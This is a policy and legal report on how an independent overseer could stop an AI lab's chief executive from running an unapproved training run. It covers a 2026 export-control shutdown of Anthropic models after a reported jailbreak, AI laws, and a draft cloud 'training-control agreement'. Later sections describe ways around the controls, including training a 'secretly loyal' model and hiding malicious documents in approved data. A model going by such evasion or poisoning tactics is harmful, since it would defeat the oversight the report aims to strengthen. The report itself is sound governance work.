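On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software.

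On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies called the government that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury Secretary. Amazon has not confirmed this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported.

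Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*.

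In a letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

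Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, the directive's trigger, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

### Whom the order bound

Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei, and its central sentence began "you must submit an application". But AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft also sold access to Anthropic's models, so switching off Anthropic's own website would not have cut off all access.

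AWS posted a notice to its customers at 9:26 p.m. Washington time. According to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), AWS wrote that "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the directive. The notice mentions no order to AWS, and there appear to be no reports that Google or Microsoft received one. AWS was following an instruction from its business partner, much as a provider follows instructions from a customer.

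If Amodei had told the cloud companies to keep selling the models, the letter would not have bound them directly. They would still have taken a serious risk, because US export rules also penalise anyone who knowingly helps another company break them. Lawyers did not assume that every reseller would stop on its own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check whether any provider was still routing their requests to the two models.

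A government order to a lab can therefore put pressure on the lab's provider once the provider knows about the order. This would help with the unapproved run only if some law let the government order the lab to stop, and going ahead without the safety committee's approval is not an export violation.

### How the order ended

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

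In the interim, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new automated filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It maintained that the jailbreak had never been dangerous, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

Lutnick described the bargain more broadly in his letter of 30 June, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. He wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Kessler told Congress that other labs now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said this kind of letter doesn't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence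 applications.

The episode lends some support to the Foundation for American Innovation's warning about executive agencies. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department had cancelled a $200 million deal. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, to Anthropic, the order looked like an overreaction at best and further punishment at worst. The public evidence doesn't establish which it was. But an official who can shut down a lab's best product by letter, and restore it after negotiations, could also ask the lab to change how it trains its models.

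A cloud provider can report a concern to the government without having any right to enforce a lab's policy. Amazon did so even though it was an investor in Anthropic, rented it computers and resold its models. Its researchers had found the problem by using a released model. They could not detect an unapproved training run this way until it was over, because it would produce nothing for them to test before then.

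### Whether Commerce could stop a training run

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something other companies may still do freely. Under export law, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. In his letter, Lutnick treated letting a foreign national use the models as such a release.

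Many lawyers doubted that access to Fable was an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explained that someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

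Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights themselves much better. An order covering them could keep a lab's foreign engineers away from a model, which would slow training considerably at most labs. It would not stop an American chief executive who had enough American engineers and an American data centre. The order would apply to both approved and unapproved training runs.

Commerce can send such letters to other companies too, and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In May 2025 it warned American companies that they may need a licence to support AI training for customers in China and certain other countries if they know the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology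 remotely. These rules can restrict which training jobs a cloud provider runs, but only because of who the foreign customer or user is.

### What the AI laws allow

Laws written specifically for AI apply whether or not anything is exported. The main American and European ones let governments act against different parties.

| Law or proposal | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | In force, with fines available since August 2026 | The lab |
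| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The lab |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The lab |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Private certifiers, and labs that seek certification |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The lab and the cloud provider |
| US rule on identifying cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024 | The cloud provider, mainly for foreign customers |

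In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model, which this report calls the lab. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when the lab's documents leave doubts, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

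Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the lab comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A lab that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal and recall apply to models already on the market. The Commission might argue that reducing a risk includes halting further training, but it would first have to complete an evaluation, and the training run could be over by then. Neither article lets the Commission give orders to a company that only rents computers to the lab.

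California's SB 53 comes closest to giving a lab's own policy the force of law. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a lab's framework required its safety committee to approve certain training runs, an unapproved run could break state law as well as company policy.

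Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month in rent, or about $1 million every 15 minutes. The lab can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so an executive could change the rule before the public heard about it.

SB 53 may help more by getting information to the committee. It bars retaliation against employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An engineer could use the channel to report the unapproved run, but a quarterly summary might reach the committee too late.

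New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's. Labs must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed the legislature's proposed ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

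The original version of California's SB 813 would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. A certifier could withdraw the certificate from a lab that ignored its own safety commitments. The risk of losing it might make an executive hesitate, but the certifier would have no power over the lab's cloud provider.

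None of these measures requires a cloud provider to enforce a lab's training policy. SB 53 creates a legal duty to follow a published safety framework, but that duty falls on the lab, which its chief executive runs.

### Two proposals that reached the provider

SB 1047 would have required the owner of a large computing cluster to identify a customer, and assess whether the customer planned to train a model covered by the bill, before renting them enough computing power to do so. The owner would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and gave too little weight to how people used them.

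The shutdown duty would have ensured that a provider could intervene even after handing over a whole cluster, and the attorney general could have sued a provider that failed to build the switch. But the bill did not give a safety committee or trustee the right to have the switch used, so a provider could have left the machines running even after receiving a letter from the committee's chair.

The other proposal, from the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. The proposal would also have given Commerce direct power over providers by letting it prohibit or restrict accounts held by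 particular foreign customers or in particular countries.

The rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, from Trump's first term, covers foreign use of American cloud services for cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Even a final rule would not apply to an American lab whose chief executive was breaking the lab's policy.

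### What a provider can see without reading the data

The fullest case for giving cloud companies a role in enforcing AI rules is by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They propose four roles:

- **Securer:** the provider protects models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** it keeps high-level records of who used how much computing power.
- **Verifier:** it checks customers' identities and some facts about their work, which could include compliance with "regulations or company policies".
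- **Enforcer:** it limits or refuses computing power to customers who break the rules.

The mention of company policies is unusual in this literature, but most of the examples of enforcement, such as refusing to run a model that lacks a government licence, concern public rules.

Providers already collect much of the information these roles need, because they have to bill customers and maintain their machines. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could probably tell, without looking at the customer's code or data, whether a job is training a model or running a finished one. Training tends to keep thousands of processors busy for long periods and exchanging data with one another, while the load on a finished model rises and falls with its users' requests.

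The other is how much computing the job has used. Suppose a job runs on 100,000 processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity. It performs 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second and passes SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations after about 29 days. The provider knows the number of processors and the hours, and can estimate the percentage from measurements such as electricity use. If that estimate were off by ten percentage points, the total would change by a quarter, but the provider could still tell a huge run from a small one.

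But a provider that watched only for enormous jobs would miss the smaller runs that can change a model's goals. A thousand of the same processors running for a week would use about 1/400 of the threshold. Heim and colleagues also say that making these methods hard to evade is an unsolved problem.

A provider can't currently tell what data a model is training on, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper suggests that "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the hardware, might one day let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, a provider would need signed approvals, as in the sample clause, to tell whether the committee had consented to a large job.

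Heim and colleagues also found that US authorities would need new powers to build the full scheme. The executive orders behind the Commerce proposal relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, whereas the scheme would also cover American customers training the most advanced models. They would include companies that supply their own computing power, so that a lab couldn't avoid the scheme by owning its data centre. They warned that labs might move their work to countries with weaker rules, and wanted other governments to adopt the scheme too.

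### Constitutional objections

Lu examined what would happen if a US law made providers look more closely at their customers' work. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. It doesn't normally apply to private companies, but a company may count as the government's agent if it searches a customer's files only because the government requires it. Lu argued that customers who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even though the data is stored on someone else's computer. Agreeing to a cloud company's standard terms would count as consent to a search only if those terms were clear and specific enough.

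Her second objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. If code is speech, a law that made Amazon write software to unlock its customers' data might force it to say something it disagrees with.

The argument about searches seems stronger than the one about speech. Apple made a similar free-speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and the court never ruled on the argument. Since 1994, federal law has also required American telephone companies to build something for the government, by designing their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. Still, such a duty would do more harm to a cloud provider that promises never to see its customers' data than it did to telephone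 companies.

Lu answers both objections by proposing to keep the law narrow. Courts have long given less protection to business records that a customer knowingly leaves with a company, so the government could probably require reports of objective facts such as the computing power used or the length of a training run. She objected to the Commerce proposal mainly because it would have required providers to flag models based on their dangerous capabilities, with no guidance on how to determine them. A provider might have to examine the model or its data to do that.

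A signature requirement would be on the safer side of this line, because the lab would hand over the committee's approval for the provider to check. These objections would mostly not apply if the requirement came from a private contract, because both amendments restrict the government and the lab would have agreed to the check.

### The promises of September 2026

Labs and the White House have also tried to fill the gaps with voluntary commitments, including two arrangements that concern finished models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary system for labs to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI did so without a formal order but said this kind of process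 should not become permanent.

Dario Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could be well placed to notice a training run that the safety committee hadn't approved. But the pledges, as reported, don't let them stop a run or instruct the companies that own the computers. An evaluator invited by the lab may also lose access after a dispute with the lab's chief executive.

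On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly promised these controls and then ignored them might face a claim for deceiving consumers, but that claim would be against the lab.

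Of the three largest cloud companies, only Google signed the accord, and it signed as a lab that trains its own models. Amazon and Microsoft made no promise under it, so if an Anthropic auditor found an unapproved training run on Amazon's machines and called AWS, AWS would be free to refer the auditor to its customer.

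## Control agreements and escrow, and a version for AI training

A control agreement is a three-party contract in which a provider promises to follow a third party's instructions without the customer's further consent. American lenders use these agreements to secure loans against bank accounts, and a bank that has signed one can't refer the lender back to its customer. An AI lab's overseer could use one with the lab's cloud provider to stop a training run.

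### How a lender gets control of a bank account

Suppose a company borrows $10 million and offers the money in its bank account as security. If the company stops repaying, the lender wants to reach that money before the company spends it. But the bank takes instructions from the company, and the lender has no way to instruct it. An overseer who learns of an unapproved training run has much the same problem with the cloud provider.

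Section 9-104 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the lender obtain "control" of the account. A lender has control automatically if it is also the bank, and it can get control by becoming the bank's customer for that account. Otherwise it usually needs a control agreement. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-104* requires the borrower, the lender and the bank to agree in a signed record that the bank will follow the lender's instructions about the money "without further consent by the debtor" (the borrower). By signing, the borrower consents in advance to those instructions.

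Martin LLP's *Instruments of Finance The Deposit Account Control Agreement* describes two common versions of the agreement. Under a "blocked" agreement, the borrower has no access to the money. Under the more common "springing" agreement, the borrower uses the account normally until the lender sends the bank a notice of exclusive control, generally after a default. The bank then follows only the lender's instructions. Either version gives the lender control, according to Lewis Rice's *“Control” Your Destiny*.

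The bank's duty to obey can also depend on conditions. New York's version of the section, which FindLaw reproduces, allows any condition except the borrower's further consent. Under a similar rule for training, the provider's duty to stop a job could depend on a signature being missing, but not on the chief executive's agreement.

Section 9-104 applies only to bank accounts, and control matters partly because it ranks the lender ahead of other creditors. No such statute would cover an agreement about computers. But the bank's promise to obey the lender is also an ordinary contractual promise, and a cloud provider could make the same kind of promise.

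A provider could also refuse to sign, as a bank can. *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-342* lets a bank decline a control agreement even if its customer asks for one. Banks usually sign because the customer wants a loan and the lender won't lend otherwise. An overseer has no loan to withhold, so an investor or a regulator would probably have to insist on the agreement.

### The standard form and the bank's protections

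Lenders and banks used to insist on their own forms, and arguments over which to use sometimes delayed loans. In February 2006 a task force of lawyers published a standard text, the American Bar Association's *Deposit Account Control Agreement*. Grodner's *Security Interests in Deposit Accounts and Investment Property* reproduces the group's report. The task force's members agreed not to argue for any term they would refuse as lender, bank or borrower.

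To take over the account, the lender sends a one-page notice to a person or department named in the agreement and attaches a copy of the signed contract. The bank must stop following the borrower's instructions by the opening of business on the second business day after it receives the notice. A notice that arrives after noon counts as arriving the next business day, so if one arrives at 1 p.m. on a Friday, the bank has until Wednesday morning.

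Lenders wanted a shorter period. The banks replied that large customers reach their accounts through several computer systems, which staff often can't shut off at once. Some members worried that a bank might warn the borrower, who could then empty the account. Others pointed out that the lender had already accepted that risk by leaving the borrower with access, and that warning the borrower might breach the bank's duty of good faith.

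The form protects the bank in several ways:

- The bank doesn't have to find out whether the borrower has defaulted or whether the lender is entitled to give the order.
- It is liable only for direct losses caused by its gross negligence or wilful misconduct.
- The borrower covers the bank's losses under the agreement, and the lender covers losses that result from following the lender's orders.
- The bank can leave on 30 days' notice, or on five business days' notice if another party seriously breaches its agreements with the bank.

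Some members objected that a bank could carelessly break its promise and owe nothing. The task force kept the term because escrow agents and trustees commonly work to the same standard. A bank that deliberately ignored a valid notice would still be liable.

The banks would also freeze an account before seeing proof that the sender could act for the lender, but they wanted that proof before they paid out any money. The same distinction makes sense for AI training. A provider can pause a job on limited evidence because it can resume the job later, but it should demand much more evidence before it deletes a model or gives someone a copy.

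The FDIC's *Account Control Agreement* is stricter. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, uses this form when it has a claim on a company's accounts. The company can't withdraw money without the FDIC's consent, except for payments that a separate contract allows. If the two give conflicting orders, the bank must follow the FDIC's. Once the FDIC has sent a notice of exclusive control, the bank must do so even if the company disputes the FDIC's right to send the notice. The bank also promises not to make a side agreement with the company that limits the bank's duty to obey the FDIC.

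### Software escrow

Software escrow protects a customer that depends on a firm's software in case the firm goes out of business. The firm deposits its source code with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds something valuable and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. If the firm fails, the agent gives the code to the customer, who can then maintain the software.

Traditional agreements often make the customer wait for the source code. Lowenstein Sandler's *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud* gives the example of a release condition that the software firm has stopped operating for 60 days. That wait may be tolerable if the software runs on the customer's own machines. If it runs in the cloud, an outage of a few minutes can disrupt the customer's business, and the source code alone won't restore the service.

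Some escrow agents therefore hold the logins to the software firm's cloud accounts. Under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), the firm deposits the usernames, passwords and security keys that give full access to those accounts. The firm must send new ones as soon as they change, and the agent may log in to check that they work.

The customer can claim the logins if the software firm becomes insolvent, closes, or seriously fails to support the product and doesn't correct the failure within ten business days. To make a claim, an officer of the customer sends the agent a sworn statement of what happened, which the agent forwards to the software firm. The firm then has ten business days to object by sending a certificate that the event never occurred or that it has fixed the problem. If it doesn't object, the agent has another ten business days to release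 the logins.

After an objection, the agent keeps everything until the two companies instruct it jointly or an arbitrator decides. The arbitrator decides only whether there was a default, using documents and without a hearing. If someone sues the agent or threatens to, it can use a procedure called interpleader, in which it deposits the source code and other materials with a court, names the rival claimants, and leaves the court to decide who should get the materials.

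### Why holding the logins isn't enough

An escrow agent holds something, while a lender with a control agreement can give instructions. An overseer who only held a spare administrator login in escrow could in principle enter the lab's account and stop the unapproved run. But the chief executive's staff could change the password that morning, and the overseer would be locked out even though the change broke the escrow agreement.

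The escrow procedure would also be too slow. Under Escrow London's template, release can take four weeks even if nobody objects, and a certificate from one official of the software firm can delay it further. If a lab used the same terms, its chief executive could sign that certificate.

The cloud provider isn't a party to the template, so it makes no promises under it. The provider's terms still govern access to the account, and Escrow London accepts no liability if the provider withholds access. SCL's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment* describes a better arrangement, in which the cloud host signs an addendum with the software firm and a "continuity partner" that can take over from the firm. The host receives a deposit worth several months of fees and gives the partner immediate access when the agreement takes effect. This is close to a control agreement for cloud computing, but it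 lets a partner take over from a failed company, whereas an overseer needs to stop one job at a company that is still operating.

### A training-control agreement

The draft below combines the lender's right to give orders with the sample clause for a trustee. The overseer is again an independent trustee, but here it signs the contract, so its rights don't depend on the law of third-party beneficiaries.

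1. **Parties.** The Provider, the Customer and the Overseer sign this agreement. The Provider shall follow the Overseer's instructions under it without the Customer's further consent, even if the Customer disputes them.
2. **Approved-configuration record.** Before each Covered Job, the Customer's safety committee shall give the Provider and the Overseer a record signed with two of the keys in Schedule B. The record shall contain the digital fingerprints of the program, the data and the starting model, the permitted range of settings, a limit on processor-hours, and an expiry date.
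3. **Trigger.** A Covered Job is any job on the machines in Schedule A that uses more than 1,000 processors or opens a model listed in Schedule C. Any model that a Covered Job produces joins Schedule C automatically. The Provider shall hold a Covered Job that has no matching record.
4. **Hold and notice.** To hold a job, the Provider shall prevent it from starting, or save its progress and pause it. The Provider shall notify the Overseer, every committee member and the Customer within one hour. The Overseer may also order a hold on any Covered Job, and the Provider shall comply within two hours. A failure to notify the Customer does not end a hold.
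5. **Decision.** Within 72 hours the Overseer shall state in writing whether a valid record matches the job. If none does, the job stays on hold until the committee signs one. If one does, or if the Overseer misses the deadline and the job has a matching record, the Provider shall release the job. The Overseer may not challenge the same record twice.
6. **Liability.** The Provider need not ask whether the Customer has followed its training policy or whether the Overseer is right. It is liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The Customer shall pay for machines that a hold leaves idle and cover the Provider's and the Overseer's costs.
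7. **Changes and exit.** Only a document signed by all three parties can change, waive or end this agreement or its schedules. This agreement prevails over any other between the Provider and the Customer. The Provider may leave on 90 days' notice. The Customer shall run Covered Jobs, and keep the models in Schedule C, only on machines covered by an agreement on these terms.
8. **Succession.** The Overseer may resign but stays in office until a successor signs. The outside body named in Schedule E chooses the successor, and nobody employed by the Customer may take part. If the Overseer does not answer a notice within 24 hours, the deputy in Schedule E acts instead.

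The agreement works like a blocked account for jobs without a record, since the provider holds them without waiting for an order. The overseer's power under clause 4 to order a hold is closer to a springing agreement. It covers cases the software can't detect, such as a record signed with stolen keys.

The last sentence of clause 4 follows the *Sample Notice of Exclusive Control Provisions* from ISDA, a trade association for derivatives markets. Under that text, the firm holding the collateral must promptly send the other side a copy of the notice, but the notice remains valid even if the firm forgets. The chief executive therefore couldn't defeat a hold by finding a mistake in the paperwork.

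Clause 3 applies to any job that opens a listed model, including the smaller runs that can change a model's goals. It also applies to serving a model to users and testing it, so the committee would have to check that the programs for these routine jobs can't alter the model, then sign long-lasting records for them.

Clause 5 limits what a silent or hostile overseer can do. If the overseer misses the deadline, an approved job resumes and an unapproved one stays on hold. If the overseer wrongly rejects a record, the committee can sign a new one. The overseer could still cause repeated delays by challenging each new record, so the agreement should let an arbitrator end them.

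### What attestation could prove about a job

The provider needs a reliable way to compare a job with its record. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The provider could calculate the fingerprints before the job starts, but someone with administrator access might replace the program afterwards.

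Confidential computing makes that substitution harder through hardware attestation. The hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the software loaded into its protected area, so an outsider can check which program is running, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains.

This can extend to training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme from the company EQTY in which keys stored in the hardware sign both a record of the first software loaded and another key, which signs any code or data loaded later. If this worked across a whole job, the provider could confirm that the approved program had loaded the approved model and data, without reading any of them.

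Attestation can also control access to a model. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a service that checks a program's fingerprint against a policy and releases decryption keys only if the fingerprint matches. A lab could encrypt its stored models and have the overseer run this service. An unapproved job could not then read the models, even if the provider let it start.

It is unclear whether attestation can cover a very large training run yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that the available systems didn't support jobs that used more than one AI processor. That limit seems out of date, because *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes attestation for systems with several Nvidia processors and encrypted links between them. But those systems are still far smaller than a cluster of thousands of processors.

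For older processors, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes keeping only the model and the checking software in the protected area. Ordinary processors do the heavy calculations, and the checking software repeats a random sample of them to catch errors or cheating.

Even with perfect attestation, a matching fingerprint shows only that the data is what the committee approved, not that it is harmless. If the chief executive had hidden a few hundred malicious documents in it before the committee signed, the job would still pass every check. A program that accepts new instructions while running could also do something unexpected without changing the fingerprint taken at launch.

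Attestation also can't show that the lab isn't running another job elsewhere. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia did not claim, as of June 2025, that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. That matters if the provider is helping the chief executive, because the provider has physical access to the machines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used this technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Using it for everyday training would be harder, because engineers fix bugs during a long run and every change to the code produces a new fingerprint. Clause 2 lets engineers adjust settings within an approved range, but new code would need new signatures.

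### The unapproved run, hour by hour

Suppose the chief executive orders the run on a Tuesday at 9 a.m. It needs only 600 processors, but it starts from the lab's newest model, which is in Schedule C.

| Time since the order | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | An engineer submits the job. The provider's software finds no matching record and holds it. | 2, 3 |
| 1 hour | The provider has notified the overseer, the committee and the lab. | 4 |
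| 2 hours | The chief executive calls the provider and orders it to start the job. The provider refuses. | 1 |
| 3 hours | The lab's lawyers threaten to claim for the delay. The provider points out that it isn't liable for following the agreement. | 6 |
| 5 hours | The committee's chair tells the overseer that nobody asked for approval. The overseer confirms in writing that no valid record exists. | 5 |
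| 26 hours | The committee meets, and the chief executive explains the run. | 2 |
| 30 hours | The committee signs a record and the job starts, or it refuses and the job stays on hold. | 2, 5 |

If the chief executive was only in a hurry, the lab has lost little more than a day. The price in SpaceX's May prospectus works out at about $5 per processor per hour, so leaving 600 processors idle for 30 hours would cost about $90,000. The cost could be lower, since the lab can use the processors for other work during the delay.

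A chief executive who sincerely disagrees with the committee can ask the full board to change the training policy. To train a secretly loyal model, however, a chief executive now has to give the committee a false account of the run or hide the change in data that looks harmless.

The result would be much worse if the provider had to wait for a notice and had as long as a bank does to act on it. If the overseer's notice arrived at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the provider could keep the job running until Friday morning, and a run that changes a model's goals might be finished by then.

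### Five ways around the agreement

**Countermanding the hold.** Clause 1 covers a direct order to ignore the hold, because the lab has agreed in advance that its objections don't count. The draft gives the provider no right to ask a court to settle a dispute between the lab and the overseer. The task force behind the bank form left out a similar right because a bank that could hand the dispute to a court might not really have agreed to obey the lender. If the provider had such a right, a chief executive could delay the overseer simply by disagreeing.

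No clause can physically stop a provider that decides to help the chief executive. The overseer could seek an injunction, but with the same costs and delays as the trustee in the sample clause. Encryption would give the overseer some protection if it controlled the keys. The chief executive might also pressure two committee members into signing. If the overseer found out, it could order a hold, but it would still have to persuade those members to withdraw their approval or get the board to replace them.

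**Amending the agreement.** Clause 7 requires the overseer's signature for any change, including changes to the schedules that list the machines and models covered. Otherwise the lab and the provider could remove a machine or a model without the overseer's consent. Clause 3 adds new models automatically, so the chief executive can't keep a model outside the agreement by not listing it. But the provider might not recognise a new model if the lab's staff disguised it as an ordinary file, and the overseer would probably need a whistleblower to discover this.

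The lab can't end the agreement alone, but the provider can leave on 90 days' notice. The lab's chief executive might push it to leave by making the relationship unpleasant or refusing to pay. The bank form lets the bank leave sooner after a serious breach. The draft omits that right so that the lab can't breach the agreement to get out sooner.

Under the FDIC's form, if the bank resigns or the FDIC has it removed, its obligations continue until the money has moved to a new bank that has signed a control agreement. The draft could add a similar promise by the lab's provider to transfer the models only to a provider that has signed the same terms. Bankruptcy is harder to plan for. Grodner explains that when a borrower enters bankruptcy, the law will probably bar the lender from giving the bank further payment instructions. A court might also suspend an overseer's powers over a bankrupt lab,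 and the draft does not solve that problem.

Clause 7 forbids the lab to train on machines without the same protection, but if the lab moves the run anyway, a new provider that never signed the agreement has no duty to hold the job. The overseer could send copies of the agreement to the other large providers in advance. English and American courts can hold a company liable for knowingly persuading another to break a contract, so a provider that had received a copy would take some risk by inviting the lab to move, though it might not be liable for merely accepting the lab's order.

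Encrypting the model offers better protection, because the overseer's service would not release the keys to machines outside the agreement. This protection fails if the lab kept an unencrypted copy or trains a new model from scratch.

The lab's own computers are the largest gap. The lab could hire an outside company to run the software that starts jobs and to sign as the provider, but the lab's staff would still control the building and the machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to enforce rules on what the chip does. Such hardware could block an unapproved job even in the lab's own data centre, but it is only a proposed design, and no clause in the draft can substitute for it.

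**Replacing the overseer.** Under Clause 8, an outside body chooses the successor, and the old overseer stays in office until the new one signs. The provider also needs to know whose orders to follow. The bank form lets a lender's representative transfer its role to a successor, and the bank may ask for reasonable proof before accepting the change. A cloud provider should confirm the change with the outside body directly, since the chief executive could send a convincing letter about a new overseer.

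The chief executive could also stop paying the overseer. Clause 6 would entitle the overseer to its costs, but it might have to sue for them while it had no income. The lab could prevent this by depositing two years of the overseer's fees when it signs, much as the cloud host in SCL's example receives several months of hosting fees.

It may be easier to replace the committee. If most of the board supports the chief executive, the board can appoint new committee members who will approve the run. The overseer must consent before their signing keys are added to Schedule B, but it would have little justification for rejecting properly appointed members. It could delay the run while it checked the appointments. After that, no clause in the draft would stop the run unless the lab's charter protects the committee.
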